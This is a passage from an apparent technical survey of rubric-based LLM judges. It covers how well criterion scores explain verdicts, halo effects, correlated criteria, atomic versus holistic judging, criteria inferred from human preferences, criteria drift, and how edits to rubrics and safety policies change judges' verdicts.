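| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

So about a quarter of the variation in GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and around nine tenths of the variation in DeepSeek-R1-32B's without reasoning, came from something other than the scores the judge had written. Rao and Callison-Burch ran a similar regression on the marks that human teaching assistants gave to chemistry exam answers. On three of the four questions, by contrast, a checklist of yes/no criteria explained at least 98.5% of the variation, with weights close to whole numbers. The assistants were presumably adding up points, which the regression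 recovered as weights.

A judge can have a low R² even if it applied its criteria. The instructions told the judges to consider how much each criterion should count for the question's subject. A judge that favours correctness in a proof and style in a poem is following those instructions, but one set of weights for all 500 questions will fit its verdicts badly. Feuer and colleagues also recorded "no preference" whenever they couldn't extract an answer, which adds noise. All four models are from 2025 or earlier, so the figures are weak evidence of how well current judges would do.

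A high R² can also be misleading. If a judge makes one overall assessment and repeats it as the score for each of five dimensions, the scores predict the verdict perfectly but give no separate information about each dimension.

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) treats the unexplained part as a bias of size √(1 − R²), which is 0.51 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.95 for the worst DeepSeek result. Its method compresses the judge's scores and adds random noise so that they don't look more certain than they are. This is useful when the judge's overall grade can't be replaced, but otherwise it is simpler to have code compute the total, which makes R² equal to 1.

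### Whether the dimensions are separate

Computing the total in code doesn't help if the judge can't tell the criteria apart. In the Arena-Hard experiment, most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93, averaged over the four judges. (A correlation of 1 would mean that everything ranked in the same order on both criteria.) A well-formatted answer can be wrong, yet the judges' scores for correctness and style hardly differed.

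*Style Outweighs Substance* (2024), an earlier analysis of the same benchmark, found more separation between the scores. It applied factor analysis to 12,000 judgements by GPT-4o, looking for a few underlying quantities that could have produced the observed scores. Correctness, completeness and style depended mainly on one shared factor, and the published figures imply correlations of about 0.81 to 0.90 between them. Conciseness and safety were largely independent of that factor, so the five scores carried about three kinds of information.

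A judge's scores on different criteria may correlate because of the halo effect, in which a rater's general impression influences every specific rating. Edward Thorndike described it in human raters in 1920. The scores may also correlate because good answers really are good in several ways at once, since a model that gets the facts right tends to write clearly too. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.94 between correctness and overall helpfulness in HelpSteer2, a collection of assistant replies with human ratings. A high correlation between criteria is therefore not enough to show that a judge has a halo effect.

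Responses that are good in one way and bad in another are a better test of whether a judge scores dimensions separately. The synthetic conversations in *Autorubric* include replies that are factually wrong but sound natural, for example. Gemini 3 Flash's agreement with the labels, corrected for chance, was 0.64 for factual accuracy and 0.72 for naturalness, where 1 is perfect. A judge that scored both from one overall impression would have trouble doing well on both. The result is encouraging, but a language model generated both the conversations and the labels, and the conflicts may be more obvious than those in real replies.

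One possible remedy for the halo effect is to score each criterion in a separate call, so that the judge can't see its other scores. *Autorubric* does this by default, but there is little evidence that it helps. When Feuer and colleagues scored the criteria one at a time, the scores changed considerably but the ranking of the models didn't. They conclude that scoring all the criteria together did not cause the failures they found. However, an unchanged ranking doesn't show how well the judge separated the criteria within each answer.

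In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, three recent judges, GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, scored 5,003 response-criterion pairs, both with the criteria together and in separate calls. Separate calls cost 1.2 to 1.8 times as much and left the main conclusions unchanged. But those conclusions were about whether cheap classifiers can replace such judges, so a smaller halo effect could have gone unnoticed.

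A judge's general tendencies can even make different benchmarks look alike. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compared 53 models' results on 56 benchmarks. Whether two benchmarks both used a language model as judge predicted the similarity of their results better than whether they were meant to measure the same concept. The finding held when the researchers replaced their default judge with another on the four benchmarks that had scores from both.

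### Counting the same quality twice

Overlapping criteria also distort the total score. Suppose a developer adds friendliness, with a weight of 0.3, to the rubric for customer replies, and the judge scores it almost exactly as it scores tone. Together the two now make up 0.6 of a total weight of 1.3, or 46%, up from 30% for tone alone. Accuracy's share falls from 50% to 38%, although the developer never decided that accuracy should matter less.

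Shen and colleagues analyse this mathematically. They treat each criterion as a vote on which of two responses is better. A criterion has an edge μ, meaning how strongly its votes favour the truly better response on average, and its errors may be correlated with those of other criteria, as recorded in a covariance matrix Σ. If the errors behave the same way whichever response is better, the probability that the weighted vote picks the wrong response is at most

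$$P(\text{wrong}) \le \exp\left(-\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{(w^\top \mu)^2}{w^\top \Sigma\, w}\right)$$

The larger the fraction, the lower this limit. Take m criteria with equal weights, equal edges, the same error variance σ², and a correlation of ρ between the errors of any two. The fraction then becomes

$$\frac{\mu^2}{\sigma^2} \cdot \frac{m}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

The second factor is the number of independent criteria that would work as well as the ones used. Five criteria count as five if their errors are uncorrelated. At a correlation of 0.5 they count as 1.7, and at 0.9 as 1.1, so the other four add almost nothing. The formula uses the correlation between errors, which can be much lower than the correlation between scores, because two criteria may agree by both being right.

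The method starts with criteria that a language model writes after seeing eight sample responses. It splits any criterion that more than two of the eight satisfy, treating it as too broad to distinguish good responses from bad ones. It then removes criteria that overlap or that favour a weaker model's responses over a stronger model's. Finally, without using human labels, it reduces the weight of criteria whose scores rise and fall together.

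On 350 difficult pairs from the benchmark JudgeBench, GPT-4o picked the better response 55.6% of the time without a rubric. With a rubric that it wrote from the prompt alone, accuracy fell to 42.9%, so a poor rubric was worse than none. The full method reached 73.3%. Most of the improvement came from better criteria, since the refined criteria reached 70.0% with equal weights and 72.4% with weights chosen by a language model. The correction for correlation made a difference of only about 12 pairs compared with equal weights, and about three compared with the language model's weights.

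### Where judges disagree

Separate scores show which criteria two judges apply differently. In *Autorubric*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored reports by three AI research tools on 65 questions. The rubrics contained 931 yes/no criteria, weighted from 1 for a desirable extra to 3 for a core finding. The two judges agreed on 78.5% of their decisions, but their agreement after correcting for chance was only moderate, at 0.53.

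The two judges, Gemini and Sonnet, disagreed on 27.9% of the criteria that required critical analysis, but on only 14% to 15% of those about listing items or depth. The total scores don't show this difference. Both judges ranked the three tools in the same order, but Gemini gave OpenAI's tool 0.77 and Sonnet gave it 0.62, so with a pass mark of 0.7 it would have passed under Gemini and failed under Sonnet. If a rubric gives analysis a high weight, as one for research reports might, the least reliable scores will have the most influence on the total.

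Judges can agree with each other without being accurate. On all seven datasets with graded scales in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, the judges agreed more with each other than with the human raters. The judges may have misread a criterion in the same way, or the human raters may have followed conventions that the written criteria leave out.

### Atomic and holistic judging

A developer can also divide up the response itself. In atomic judging, as the term is used in work on factual accuracy, the judge splits an answer into individual claims and checks each one. In holistic judging, the judge considers the answer as a whole. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared the two using the same judge model, inputs and level of detail in the instructions. The judge decided whether a reference text supported an answer fully, partly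 or not at all, and an answer that left out part of the reference counted as partly supported.

One dataset, ASQA, consists of ambiguous questions whose references contain several correct answers. Zhang used 200 questions and judged two answers to each: a copy of the reference and a version with only half of its short answers. Accuracy depended on what the judge split into claims:

| Judge | Splits the answer | Splits nothing (holistic rubric) | Splits the reference |
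|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 77.8% | 85.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 56.5% | 72.0% | 93.3% |
| Gemini Flash Lite | 55.0% | 69.8% | 86.8% |

Splitting the answer did worst because an incomplete answer can consist entirely of true claims. The judge lists the claims, confirms each one and rates the answer as fully supported. With this method, GPT-4.1 labelled only 16% of the half answers as partial. Telling the judge to consider completeness as well didn't close the gap in a smaller test. Splitting the reference worked because it gave the judge a list of what the answer should contain, but it used 28% to 29% more tokens (the units of text that models process) than the holistic rubric.

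The two methods ranked differently on TruthfulQA, where the bad answers were common misconceptions. Splitting the answer into claims was at least as accurate as the holistic rubric for all four judges Zhang tested there, and clearly better for two. A list of an answer's claims includes its errors but not its omissions.

These results depend heavily on the labels. Zhang produced the half answers mechanically, so splitting the reference nearly repeats the procedure that created the labels. Zhang also labelled 60 answers by hand and was more lenient, accepting, for example, the date the states ratified the 13th Amendment even though the reference also covered its passage. Under these labels, splitting the answer did slightly better than the holistic rubric for all three judges, and splitting the reference did worst. The methods differed by only a few answers, but the differences show that the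 best design depends on whether an incomplete answer counts as wrong.

The holistic judge also had a rubric that named correctness and completeness, so the experiment is not evidence that one overall score beats a separate score for each quality.

### Whether quality is a sum of parts

Some critics would reject scoring on separate dimensions because they think quality is not a sum of parts. A weighted sum assumes that a point on one criterion is worth the same whatever the other scores are. But a warm, confident tone improves a correct medical answer and makes a wrong one more dangerous, because the patient is more likely to believe it. The weighted sum adds the same amount for tone in both cases. Other qualities seem to belong only to the whole. For example, a joke can have a clear set-up, good timing and a surprising ending and still not be funny.

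The example of tone is an objection to simply adding scores, and a developer can answer it while keeping the scores separate. A gate already makes the value of every other criterion depend on whether there is a fatal fault. A criterion can also describe a combination directly, such as "the answer is only as confident as the evidence allows". Interactions between criteria may also matter less than critics expect. In the Arena-Hard experiment, allowing for squares and products of the five criterion scores raised R² by only 0.02 to 0.04, so interactions between those criteria were mostly not why the judges' overall verdicts departed from a weighted sum. The experiment tested AI judges, though, and people's standards may differ.

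The joke example is harder to answer, because no formula can make up for a criterion that nobody has managed to write. But we can still check whether a sum of criteria predicts people's choices better than the same judge's overall verdict. Shen and colleagues compared the two on 10,200 human preferences between chatbot answers. GPT-4o's overall verdict matched people's choices 67.1% of the time. Criteria it wrote from the prompt alone reached 55.2%, and criteria it wrote after seeing sample answers reached 64.7%. With the refined criteria and corrected weights, accuracy rose to 73.7%.

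With this judge, the combined scores from ordinary machine-written rubrics did worse than a single overall verdict, as the critics would expect. But a better set of criteria beat the overall verdict by 6.6 points, so the critics are wrong that separate scoring must do worse. The refined method also used more computation, which may explain some of its advantage, and it still disagreed with people on about one pair in four. Some of those disagreements may reflect qualities that no criterion captured, and others may reflect differences of taste.

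A developer who finds the objection convincing can include an overall score as one component of the total. Mu and colleagues did something similar when they added the scores from their safety rules to the score of an ordinary reward model. The total can then reward qualities that nobody has written down, but the criteria no longer explain all of it.

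## Criteria written down from human judgements

Tacit criteria are standards that people apply without having put them into words. The name comes from Polanyi's remark in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966) that "we can know more than we can tell". Most people can pick out a friend's face in a crowd, but few could describe it well enough for a stranger to do the same. Polanyi noted that the police drew out some of this knowledge by having witnesses choose from pictures of noses, eyes and mouths. Researchers do something similar when they extract criteria from preference data. People choose between responses, and a language model tries to describe what the choices have in common.

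Externalising a tacit criterion means writing it down so that someone else can use it. The written rule should predict how the people it came from will judge new cases, and those people should recognise it as theirs, or at least accept it when they read it.

A rule can predict people's choices well without being one they would recognise. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) checked candidate rules against three collections of human preferences between chatbot answers. In AlpacaEval, a rule favouring numbered lists applied to only 12% of the pairs but matched 73% of the choices in those pairs. In PRISM, a rule favouring the response that "is overly lengthy and lacks brevity" applied to nearly every pair and matched 58% of the choices. Hardly anyone would defend choosing an answer because it is too long. The annotators may have liked answers that covered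 more, which also tend to be longer, but Findeis and colleagues didn't ask them. They acknowledge that their rules only correlate with the choices and that several different sets of rules may fit the same data equally well.

A rule that annotators endorse can also mispredict their choices. Annotators sometimes prefer a confident answer to a truthful one, according to earlier research that Findeis and colleagues cite, though most of them would presumably endorse the rule "prefer the truthful answer".

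Whether annotators would recognise a rule as their own matters more for some purposes than for others. For a developer checking a dataset for bias, a rule the annotators would disown may be the most useful discovery. But a judge that applied the rule "prefer longer responses" to new responses would reward padding.

### Inferring principles from choices

Constitutional AI starts with principles and uses them to produce preference labels. Inverse Constitutional AI starts with the labels and looks for a short list of principles, c, that lets a judge model M reproduce them:

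$$\arg\max_{c}\ \text{agreement}\big(p_o,\ p_M(c)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |c| \le n$$

Here p_o stands for the original choices and p_M(c) for the choices the judge makes when it has the principles. Agreement is the share of pairs on which the two coincide, and n is the maximum number of principles. The method has five steps:

1. A language model reads one pair and the human choice, and proposes principles that might explain it, such as "select the more polite output". It does this for every pair.
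2. A program converts each principle into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups similar principles together.
3. The program keeps one principle from each group, picked at random.
4. A language model applies each remaining principle to the pairs and answers that it favours one response, favours the other, or isn't relevant.
5. The program discards principles that don't help to reproduce the choices and those that are relevant to fewer than 10% of the pairs. It ranks the rest by right answers minus wrong ones and keeps the top n.

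Suppose there are 65 pairs. A principle about politeness is relevant to 40 of them, matches 28 choices and contradicts 12, so its net score is 16. A principle against discouraging people from seeing a doctor is relevant to only 5 pairs and matches all 5 choices. The program discards it because 5 out of 65 is below the 10% threshold. The threshold keeps out rules that fit a few pairs by accident, but it can also remove a standard that matters a lot in rare cases.

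The method needs little data. Findeis and colleagues used 65 pairs from AlpacaEval to extract principles and another 65 to test them. GPT-4o matched people's choices about as well with the principles as without them. This result is hard to interpret because developers have already trained such models on human preferences, so the principles had little to add.

They therefore also reversed all the labels, so the judge had to prefer the answers people had rejected. Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels. With principles extracted from 65 reversed pairs, it agreed with 66%. In a larger run, with 324 pairs for extraction and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles gave the judge a standard that it would not have applied on its own. However, a rule for reversed labels can be as crude as preferring the less helpful answer, so this is weak evidence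 that the method can find subtle standards. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same principles, so the judge model must also be able to follow a rule that goes against its training.

The principles have to be tested, because a language model can easily produce plausible explanations for a choice, and many of them don't hold for other choices. When Findeis and colleagues left out the testing and filtering steps, performance fell on every dataset they tried, and on the reversed labels it was no better than guessing.

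### Inducing criteria and compressing them

*From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* (Xie, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents Auto-Rubric, a method that tests criteria as soon as it has written them. A language model reads a pair of responses and the human choice between them, then writes criteria to separate the better response from the worse one. A judge compares the two responses using these criteria. If it picks the response that people rejected, the language model revises the criteria and the judge tries again, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences, the judge picked the response people preferred for 86.1% of the pairs at first and 95.8% after the revisions. These figures measure only how well the criteria fit the pairs they were written for.

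This produces many overlapping criteria. To reduce them to a core set R, a program adds one criterion at a time, always choosing the one that most increases a quantity called the coding rate:

$$C(R) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\left(I + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2 |R|}\,E^\top E\right)$$

E is a matrix with the embeddings of the criteria as its columns, I is the identity matrix, |R| is the number of criteria, and ε is a tolerance that Xie and colleagues set to 0.5. The rate is high when the criteria differ in meaning. If every embedding has length 1 and the logarithm is natural, a single criterion has a rate of 0.80. Adding an exact duplicate leaves the rate unchanged, adding a criterion with a similarity of 0.9 to the first raises it to 0.88, and adding an unrelated one raises it to 1.10. Because |R| is in the denominator, adding more near-duplicates eventually lowers the rate.

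On HelpSteer3, the process stopped after 70 pairs with about 60 criteria, which the method then grouped under five headings, including factual accuracy and clarity. The coding rate formula doesn't use the human choices, so it makes the criteria varied but doesn't ensure that they include the ones that mattered most to the annotators. It still outperformed random selection, with 82.3% accuracy against 79.1% on the benchmark RewardBench 2 when Qwen3-32B was the judge.

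Xie and colleagues compared criteria from their method, Auto-Rubric, with those from Inverse Constitutional AI on four benchmarks. The smaller judge, Qwen3-8B, averaged 81.8% without a rubric, 84.5% with Inverse Constitutional AI and 84.6% with Auto-Rubric. The larger judge, Qwen3-32B, averaged 82.5%, 83.5% and 86.3%, respectively. Auto-Rubric's more elaborate procedure therefore made almost no difference for the smaller judge and a moderate difference for the larger one.

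Xie and colleagues also tried UltraFeedback, a dataset labelled by GPT-4 instead of people, and the resulting criteria did almost as well, at 84.4% with Qwen3-8B. They reasonably regard this as a sign of robustness, but it also suggests that the method mostly finds standards that people and language models already share. One of the criteria from HelpSteer3 is to verify key factual claims, which was already an explicit standard.

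Lin and colleagues applied both methods to their own expert-rated conversations, where the standards are harder to state. Inverse Constitutional AI produced eight rules, one of which favours responses that avoid emotional language and exclamation marks. Auto-Rubric produced five categories of advice, including matching the user's tone and responding with appropriate warmth. The rule about exclamation marks might predict the experts' choices well if gushing replies tend to contain them. But an expert who wants a companion chatbot to be warm would probably not recognise "avoid emotional language" as their own standard.

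### Consensus and divergence

A method that infers rules from judgements also needs a policy for cases where people disagree. In *GrowLoop*, the three experts rate replies as fatal (0), poor (1) or good (2). Lin and colleagues call the 364 replies on which all three agreed the consensus zone and the remaining 348 the divergence zone. The experts disagreed on nearly half the replies, but they still agreed far more often than the roughly one in nine expected if they had picked scores at random.

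The judge has to match the experts only in the consensus zone. In the divergence zone, it can give any score that a reasonable person could give. The system also learns its rubric only from consensus cases. It uses 200 replies from 50 other conversations, four per conversation, and all three experts agreed on each reply.

This stops the system from adjusting its rules to fit split votes, but the rules then come from unusually clear cases and may be a poor guide to borderline replies. If agreement on each reply were independent and as common as in the larger set, only about 7% of conversations would have unanimous votes on four replies.

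The method found at least one rule that none of the experts had stated. In one conversation, a user who is stir-frying asks a voice assistant when to turn the heat back on and add the Sichuan peppercorns. The experts preferred a one-sentence reply to a longer one with more tips. The system had already inferred from other conversations that extra detail is a fault when the user is short of time, so it also chose the shorter reply. Most cooks would probably accept this rule once they read it, although Lin and colleagues do not report asking the experts whether they accept it.

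Lin and colleagues tested the divergence zone on only two cases. In one, a user says late at night that life is exhausting, and the chatbot replies in a casual tone. The experts gave the reply 0, 1 and 2, and the judge gave it 2. The experts had given every possible score, so any score from the judge would have matched one of theirs. In the other case, a user with raised liver enzymes asks whether to go back to hospital, and the chatbot advises against it for now. The experts gave this reply 2, 2 and 1, while the judge gave it 0 for discouraging medical advice. Lin and colleagues count this as a success too, because the judge identified a danger that the experts had not mentioned.

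The argument may be right about the medical case. But if a score that matches one expert is reasonable, and a score that matches none can be too, it is unclear what would count as a failure. A better test would mix the judge's verdicts with deliberately bad ones and check whether new experts could tell them apart.

### Noise or different standards

Raters may disagree because of noise (slips of attention or arbitrary choices) or because they apply different standards. Lin and colleagues argue for the second explanation, with persuasive examples. In one, a user who has just argued with her boyfriend says she is going to bed, and the chatbot wishes her well in a single line. One expert found the reply too brief to comfort her. Another thought it was suitably restrained, since she wanted to be alone. Both judgements rest on a sensible view of what she needs, and reading more carefully would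 not settle the disagreement.

But examples can't show how much of the disagreement is of this kind. A direct test would have the experts score the same replies again some weeks later. Noise would explain most of the disagreement if they changed their own scores about as often as they differed from each other, while different standards would be the better explanation if their scores were stable. Lin and colleagues don't report repeat scores. The medical case suggests that experts also disagree because they overlook things they would care about if someone pointed them out.

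Findeis and colleagues offer some evidence that people's standards differ. They extracted separate principles for two users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots, from 9 choices by one user and 12 by the other. Each set helped a judge reproduce that user's choices but didn't transfer well to the other user's. They found the same pattern for two groups born in different regions. One group's principles favoured concise answers, while the other's often favoured more detail.

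However, there was too little data for a separate test set, so the principles were tested on the same choices they were derived from. Even principles fitted to random choices would reproduce those choices better than someone else's. The results could therefore reflect noise or different standards.

Adding raters and taking a majority vote reduces noise in the judgements. But if raters disagree because their standards differ, a majority vote imposes one group's taste on everyone. In that case it makes more sense to write separate rubrics for different users, or to leave the disputed quality out of the score.

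### Criteria drift

A person's own standard can also change during grading. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) studied nine professionals who use language models in their products. They tried EvalGen, a tool that helps people build automatic checks of a model's output. A language model suggests criteria, which the user can edit, and then writes several versions of a check for each one. Meanwhile, the user grades outputs as good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that agree best with those grades.

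The participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they also worked out their criteria by grading. Even those who graded some outputs before choosing criteria refined the criteria as they graded more, and some went back and changed earlier grades. Shankar and colleagues call this criteria drift. For example, a developer grading product descriptions may have no view on exclamation marks until the tenth description contains six of them. The developer then adds a criterion, and some of the first nine grades may no longer be right.

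Drift is a problem for any method that infers rules from a fixed set of labels. Early and late labels may reflect different standards, and a rule that fits both reasonably well may match neither standard. Drift also complicates recognition, since people may reject a rule at first and accept it after seeing an output that breaks it.

The qualitative study by Shankar and colleagues makes it plausible that a first draft of a rubric will usually be incomplete. They also conclude that criteria can't be fully determined before people have judged any outputs, but a study of nine people working on one task can't establish that. The tool also asked participants to think about their criteria, which may have encouraged changes.

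### Human rubrics against a judge's own

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found in *RubricBench* that rubrics written before anyone has seen a response can work very well, though they should work badly if criteria emerge only during grading. Their benchmark, released in March 2026, contains 1,147 tasks, each with two responses and a label for the one people preferred. They selected difficult tasks from existing datasets, such as pairs in which the worse response is at least 1.5 times as long, looks better organised or sounds more confident.

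Two annotators independently wrote a rubric for each task from the instruction alone. A senior reviewer then merged the two versions and kept only criteria on which the annotators agreed. The finished rubrics have 2 to 10 yes/no items. Each judge compared the responses without a rubric, with a rubric that it had written itself, and with the human rubric:

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between own and human (points) |
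|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Without a rubric, two judges did worse than the 50% expected from guessing, presumably because the selected pairs contain misleading cues. The judges' own rubrics usually helped only a little, and accuracy was 22 to 28 points higher with human rubrics than with those. The judges could evidently apply good criteria but had trouble writing them. The gap was nearly as wide for Gemini 3 Pro as for the much weaker GPT-4o-mini, although developers have released stronger models since.

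In one task, a user asks what the savings will be on 120,000 over 30 years but doesn't give an interest rate. The human rubric requires the response to notice the omission and ask for the rate. The model's rubric checks the arithmetic instead, so it favours a response that assumes 3% and calculates a total. Across five methods of generating rubrics with models, the models' criteria covered only 26% to 54% of the human ones, and 54% to 76% of the models' criteria matched nothing in the human rubrics. Zhang and colleagues call the unmatched criteria hallucinations, which is too harsh, because a criterion can be sensible even if the annotators left it out.

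Generating more criteria didn't help. GPT-4o-mini scored 48.0% when it sampled 4 rubrics and 46.8% when it sampled 32. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, compared with 58.0% with its own.

These results are compatible with criteria drift. An incomplete rubric can still pick the better of two responses, particularly when the worse one fails a basic requirement. The reviewers also removed subjective criteria and tried some of the rubrics on sample responses before finalising them. The benchmark therefore shows that people can write down shared standards in advance when asked. It is much weaker evidence about matters of taste, and Zhang and colleagues doubt that yes/no items can capture quality in creative writing.

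### Whether some judgement resists writing

Royce Sadler, who studied grading in universities, raised a more basic objection to fixing written criteria beforehand in *Indeterminacy in the Use of Preset Criteria for Assessment and Grading* (2009). He pointed out that a marker may find an essay brilliant although it doesn't stand out on the listed criteria, or mediocre although it does well on them. A marker may also notice an important strength or flaw that isn't on the list. In a 1989 paper, Sadler had suggested that this happens because experienced markers keep many criteria in the background and become aware of one only when a piece of work departs from what they expect.

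Sadler makes a good case that no list will be complete before judging starts, and his explanation would lead us to expect criteria drift. But this doesn't show that expert judgement can't be written down. A marker who notices an unlisted flaw can often name it and add it to the list. Even when experts can't name a criterion, someone else may be able to infer it from their choices, as the cooking example shows. A list can also reveal flaws that experts miss. If Lin and colleagues are right about the medical reply, their rubric revealed a danger that three experts had let pass.

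Zhang and colleagues attribute the errors that remained with human rubrics in RubricBench partly to ambiguous tasks and partly to judges that applied the rubrics badly. In one case, a judge noted that a response failed a required criterion but chose it anyway because it explained the problem better. These errors, too, are therefore not clear evidence that some criteria can't be written down.

Applying a criterion takes skill even when the criterion is written down. Polanyi made this point about the police method, in which a witness still has to match the pictures of noses to the remembered face and can't say how. Some criteria require more of this skill than others. The rubric in *GrowLoop* marks a reply down if it contains three or more sentences that the user didn't ask for, which almost any careful reader could check. For empathy, it reserves the top score for replies that make the listener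 feel truly understood, which leaves far more to the judge model's own judgement.

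## Criteria that people can edit

*GrowLoop* requires only that a person can change an editable judge's written criteria, but a developer can rewrite a rule without affecting the judge's verdicts. A stricter definition requires that a person can read the rule, that changing it changes the verdicts it should, that other verdicts stay the same, and that the person making the change can predict its effect.

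Suppose a judge has passed 1,000 replies by a shop's chatbot, 100 of which promise a delivery date. The developer then adds a rule against such promises. The judge now fails 80 of those 100 replies, but it also fails 45 of the other 900. This means 36% of the changed verdicts are mistakes, and 20 promises still pass. Someone who checked only the failure rate could think the edit had worked, because the rate rose by 12.5 percentage points, close to the expected 10.

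To edit criteria, people need a text that persists between verdicts and that the judge receives every time. Typing "be stricter about promises" into a chat with the judge model doesn't meet this requirement. The verdicts may change, but the instruction is lost when the conversation ends, and nobody can compare this week's standard with last week's.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes how companies usually build a safety classifier, a model that sorts content into safe and unsafe. People label thousands of examples according to a written policy, and the classifier learns from the labels without seeing the policy. So, as in Constitutional AI, editing the policy changes no verdicts until someone retrains the model on new labels. Giving a traditional reward model the policy text doesn't solve this either. *RewardAnything* (2025), which presents a reward model trained to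 follow written principles, reports that traditional ones often struggle to adapt to principles from outside their training.

### Changing the weights

The simplest edit changes numbers. In the earlier example of two replies to a customer, response A scored 5, 4 and 2 on accuracy, tone and length, and response B scored 4 on all three. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, A won by 4.1 to 4.0. A developer who finds the chatbot too wordy changes the weights to 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4:

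$$S_A = 0.4 \cdot 5 + 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.4 \cdot 2 = 3.6, \qquad S_B = 0.4 \cdot 4 + 0.2 \cdot 4 + 0.4 \cdot 4 = 4.0$$

Now B wins. The judge model doesn't have to run again, because its scores haven't changed and code computes the weighted sum. The developer can therefore see the edit's effect on every stored comparison before adopting it.

The effect is foreseeable, but it extends beyond wordy replies. For example, suppose response C scores 4, 5 and 3, and response D scores 4, 3 and 4. Under the old weights C wins by 4.1 to 3.7, mostly because of its better tone. Under the new ones both score 3.8. The developer wanted shorter replies but has also made friendliness count for less. Weights of 0.375, 0.225 and 0.4 would keep the old ratio between accuracy and tone. C would then stay ahead of D by 0.05, and B would still beat A.

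### Changing the words

Suppose the developer instead keeps the original weights and tries to favour B by rewriting the length criterion from "the reply is not too long" to "the reply contains nothing the customer didn't ask for". B opens with an apology, which the customer didn't ask for, so the judge lowers its length score from 4 to 2. A's length score falls from 2 to 1. The totals are now 3.9 for A and 3.6 for B, so A wins by more than before.

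Nobody could have calculated this result in advance, because it depends on how the judge model interprets the new sentence. With another judge, the apology might not have affected the score. The edit might also have changed the scores for accuracy and tone if the judge scored all three criteria in one call. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) treats such interference between criteria as a reliability problem of joint scoring. If each criterion has a separate call, the prompts for accuracy and tone don't contain the edited sentence, so those scores can vary only as much as they would on any rerun.

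*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (Huynh, Shelby and colleagues, 2026) measured how editing a rubric changes a judge's agreement with people. It used existing human scores for school essays and for language models' answers to instructions. GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B scored the same texts with the original and edited rubrics. For the essays, the edited rubrics added background information and three sample essays (one strong, one middling, one weak), and the judge scored each criterion in a separate call. The human graders had seen only the original rubrics, so the edits were attempts to help a judge apply an existing standard. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about changes to the standard itself.

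Kendall's τ measures how well the judge agrees with humans. It is 1 if both put the texts in the same order and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. With GPT-4o, the edited rubrics led to better agreement than the original ones on all 13 essay criteria. On word choice, for example, τ rose from 0.45 to 0.55. With Llama, the same edit lowered τ from 0.55 to 0.51, and agreement also fell significantly on two other criteria. Cutting the rubrics for overall grades from 10–18 sample essays to three lowered GPT-4o's agreement with humans on two essay questions and raised it on a third.

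Both judges date from 2024, so the particular gains may not carry over to current models. But the opposite results for word choice show that the effect of new wording is hard to predict, so a developer has to test an edit on the judge that will use it.

The experiment is also better evidence for separate calls than the halo effect tests were. When GPT-4o answered yes/no questions about whether a text followed its instructions, τ was 0.46 with one question per call and 0.17 with all the questions in one call. Llama's figures were almost the same. Both models tended to answer yes too often when they had the whole list. Separate calls helped less on the essays, and GPT-4o did better with joint scoring on a few criteria.

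### Reworded policies and changed policies

A judge that follows its written criteria should respond when their meaning changes, but not when they are only rephrased. Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, tested both requirements on judges that read a safety policy and a record of an AI agent's actions, then answer "safe" or "unsafe". They point out that it would be a mistake to test only whether verdicts stay the same when the policy is rephrased, because a judge that never read the policy would pass.

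They first had a language model reword the policy in three ways: rearranging sentences, replacing words with synonyms, and moving the exceptions from the middle of the text to the front. Three annotators had to agree that a rewrite kept the same obligations, scope, exceptions, burden of proof, default rule and threshold. Some verdicts change even when the policy doesn't, so Weng and colleagues also ran the identical prompt three times and subtracted the resulting rate:

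$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P(\text{verdict changes after a rewrite}) - P(\text{verdict changes on a rerun})$$

A second kind of edit softened the policy slightly, from "must not" to "should avoid". A third replaced a strict policy with a lenient one that covered the same risks, for instance by counting only "clear and significant violations" instead of any violation.

| Judge | Changes on a rerun | Excess after equivalent rewrites (points) | Excess after "should avoid" (points) | Changes from strict to lenient |
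|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.1 | 1.0 | 61.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.6 | 4.9 | 32.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 3.5 | −2.5 | 70.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 7.6 | 6.1 | 35.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6.3% | −0.8 | 1.2 | 59.0% |

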